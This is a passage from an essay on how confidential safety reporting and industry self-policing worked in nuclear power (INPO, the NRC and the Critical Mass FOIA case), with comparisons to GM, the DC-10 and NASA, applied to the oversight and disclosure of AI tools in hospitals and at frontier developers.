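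This gives the industry much stronger reasons to police its members than chemical companies had under Responsible Care. A chemical company could suffer from a competitor's bad reputation, but it did not have to pay any of the competitor's costs.

#### The regulator in the background

Peer pressure did not work on every utility. For years INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about it. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then made its case to the company's board in very harsh terms, and the chief executive left in 1988. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depends on the NRC, because utilities know that the regulator can act if they ignore their peers.

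NRC inspectors can read INPO's evaluation reports at the plants, and the two organisations cooperate openly on some work, such as jointly preparing NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) for the international Convention on Nuclear Safety. The NRC also inspects the plants itself and publishes its findings, so people living nearby do not have to rely on INPO to disclose whether a plant has broken safety rules.

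The industry's record improved after INPO's founding. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than two by the early 1990s. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and no group of American plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin steel lining. Both INPO and the NRC had sent people to the plant during the years the damage was growing.

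#### Critical Mass v. NRC

INPO also writes reports on notable incidents and sends them to all its members, so that plants can learn from each other's mistakes. It gave copies to the NRC on condition that the agency would not release them without permission. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group linked to Public Citizen, asked for them under the Freedom of Information Act. The NRC refused, citing an exemption for confidential commercial information.

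Until then, courts had applied a 1974 test that let an agency withhold such information only if disclosure would make it harder for the government to obtain similar information or would seriously harm the provider's competitive position. In April 1991, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Later that year, the full court threw out the panel's judgment and agreed to hear the case itself.

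In August 1992 the court ruled for the NRC by seven votes to four. The majority kept the 1974 test for information that companies are legally required to provide. For information they provide voluntarily, it adopted a test that was much easier to meet, under which an agency could withhold anything the company would not customarily release to the public. INPO did not customarily release its incident reports, so they stayed secret.

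Part of the court's reasoning was that if the NRC published the reports, INPO might stop sending them, or plant workers might become less frank with INPO's investigators. The campaigners argued that the NRC could have ordered the utilities to hand over the same information. The majority answered that the Act does not oblige an agency to use its powers in whatever way would make the most information public.

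Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then a judge on this court, dissented. She objected that the new test depends on the company's habits instead of on any harm from disclosure. A company that has always kept something secret can therefore go on doing so. An agency can also avoid public scrutiny by asking for documents instead of demanding them.

Critics of INPO also argue that people near a plant bear much of the risk of an accident, but only the operators and their insurer see the rating. In 1993 Public Citizen analysed leaked INPO evaluations and argued that they described many problems missing from the NRC's public assessments of the same plants. This gap supports publication, since residents were getting an incomplete picture, but one would also expect it if INPO's teams could be franker in private, which supports confidentiality. The leak cannot show whether the teams would have found the same problems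 if they had expected the public to read about them.

In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the requirement of serious competitive harm. Information that companies must provide can now also count as confidential if they customarily keep it private, at least when the government has promised not to disclose it.

### Differences between the two pairs

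Selection effects make it risky to generalise from these cases. GM and the DC-10 are famous because people died, and NASA's system and INPO partly because many people admire them. INPO's secrecy also makes its reputation harder to check. Still, the cases differ in several ways that could matter.

| | GM ignition switch | DC-10 door | NASA's reports | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the regulator see the problem? | Yes | Yes | Yes, without names | Yes |
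| Did it use its power? | No, until 2014 | No, until after the Paris crash | It can act on alerts | Yes, at Peach Bottom |
| Who received the lesson? | Dealers | Airlines; the NTSB published the hazard | Anyone in aviation, and the public | All operators |
| Did those who received it share the danger or cost? | Hardly | Airlines did | Crews do | Yes |
| Did anyone routinely check the response? | No | No | No | Yes, about every two years |

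Regulators' access to non-public safety information made little difference by itself. NHTSA had GM's bulletin, and the FAA knew more about the DC-10 door than almost anyone. At Peach Bottom, however, the NRC was willing to close the plant, which made private criticism from others more credible.

Making the recipients of non-public safety guidance share the consequences of an accident probably helps safety more than secrecy hurts it. Nuclear operators pay for each other's accidents and pilots can die in theirs, but GM's dealers lost almost nothing if a customer drove away with a heavy key ring. The DC-10 complicates this explanation because airlines had strong reasons to want a working door. However, they could do little to protect themselves from a false factory record.

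The most useful difference for AI is what stays secret. A system can protect candour by hiding who made a mistake while still sharing how to avoid it. NASA removes a pilot's name and publishes the mistake, and INPO hides a plant's rating but sends the incident report to every other plant. GM did almost the reverse, because its customers did not receive the advice itself.

### How AI deployment compares

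Regulators are beginning to get access to AI guidance, but mostly from the largest developers. The EU's AI Office can fine these companies and read their safety reports, so it is the closest equivalent to the NRC. An American hospital using the overnight-risk tool may have no such regulator, since many predictive tools fall outside the FDA's review.

AI developers do not share liability as nuclear operators do. If a hospital's AI tool harms a patient, the developer's competitors pay nothing and may gain a customer. The members of the Frontier Model Forum could all suffer from the public reaction to a disaster, which gives them some reason to watch each other, but the Forum has no published equivalent of INPO's inspections or ratings. Embedded assessors are closer to INPO's teams, but the companies choose them and set the terms, and no regulator is prepared to act if a company ignores their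 findings.

An insurer could supply some of the missing pressure. A mutual company owned by hospitals could refuse to cover tools that had never been externally validated, or charge more when a hospital had no procedure for patients a tool misjudges. Peer pressure among chief executives would be harder to reproduce, because the United States has about 6,000 hospitals, while the heads of the few dozen utilities in 1980 could fit into one room.

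The *Critical Mass* ruling will probably make the AI companies' voluntary arrangements less visible. A federal agency would have a strong legal basis for refusing to release the internal standards or audit reports a company produces under the White House Accord if the company provided them voluntarily and normally kept such documents private. A law requiring companies to publish these documents, as SB 53 does for safety frameworks, would avoid this problem.

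Health care has the beginnings of a system like NASA's. Since 2005, American law has allowed hospitals to report safety problems confidentially to patient safety organisations, which study them and share what they learn. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals use blinded reports of this kind for problems involving AI. A nurse could describe a dialysis patient who deteriorated despite a low score, and the organisation could remove the names of the nurse, the patient and the hospital. To be as useful as NASA's database, the organisation would also have to publish the tool's name and enough detail for a nurse elsewhere to recognise the same problem. California's annual report on incidents will give aggregated totals without those details.

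AI law has no general equivalent of the American rule on car makers' messages to dealers, although the EU's public database will cover the instructions for some high-risk systems. Under a similar rule, a developer that warned hospitals about a fault in its model would also have to send the warning to a regulator, which would publish it. The developer could keep its code and training data private. Unlike the car owners, who could have followed GM's advice themselves, a hospital patient usually could not act on the warning alone. It would help her only if a relative, a doctor or a patient group read it and persuaded the ward to change what it did.
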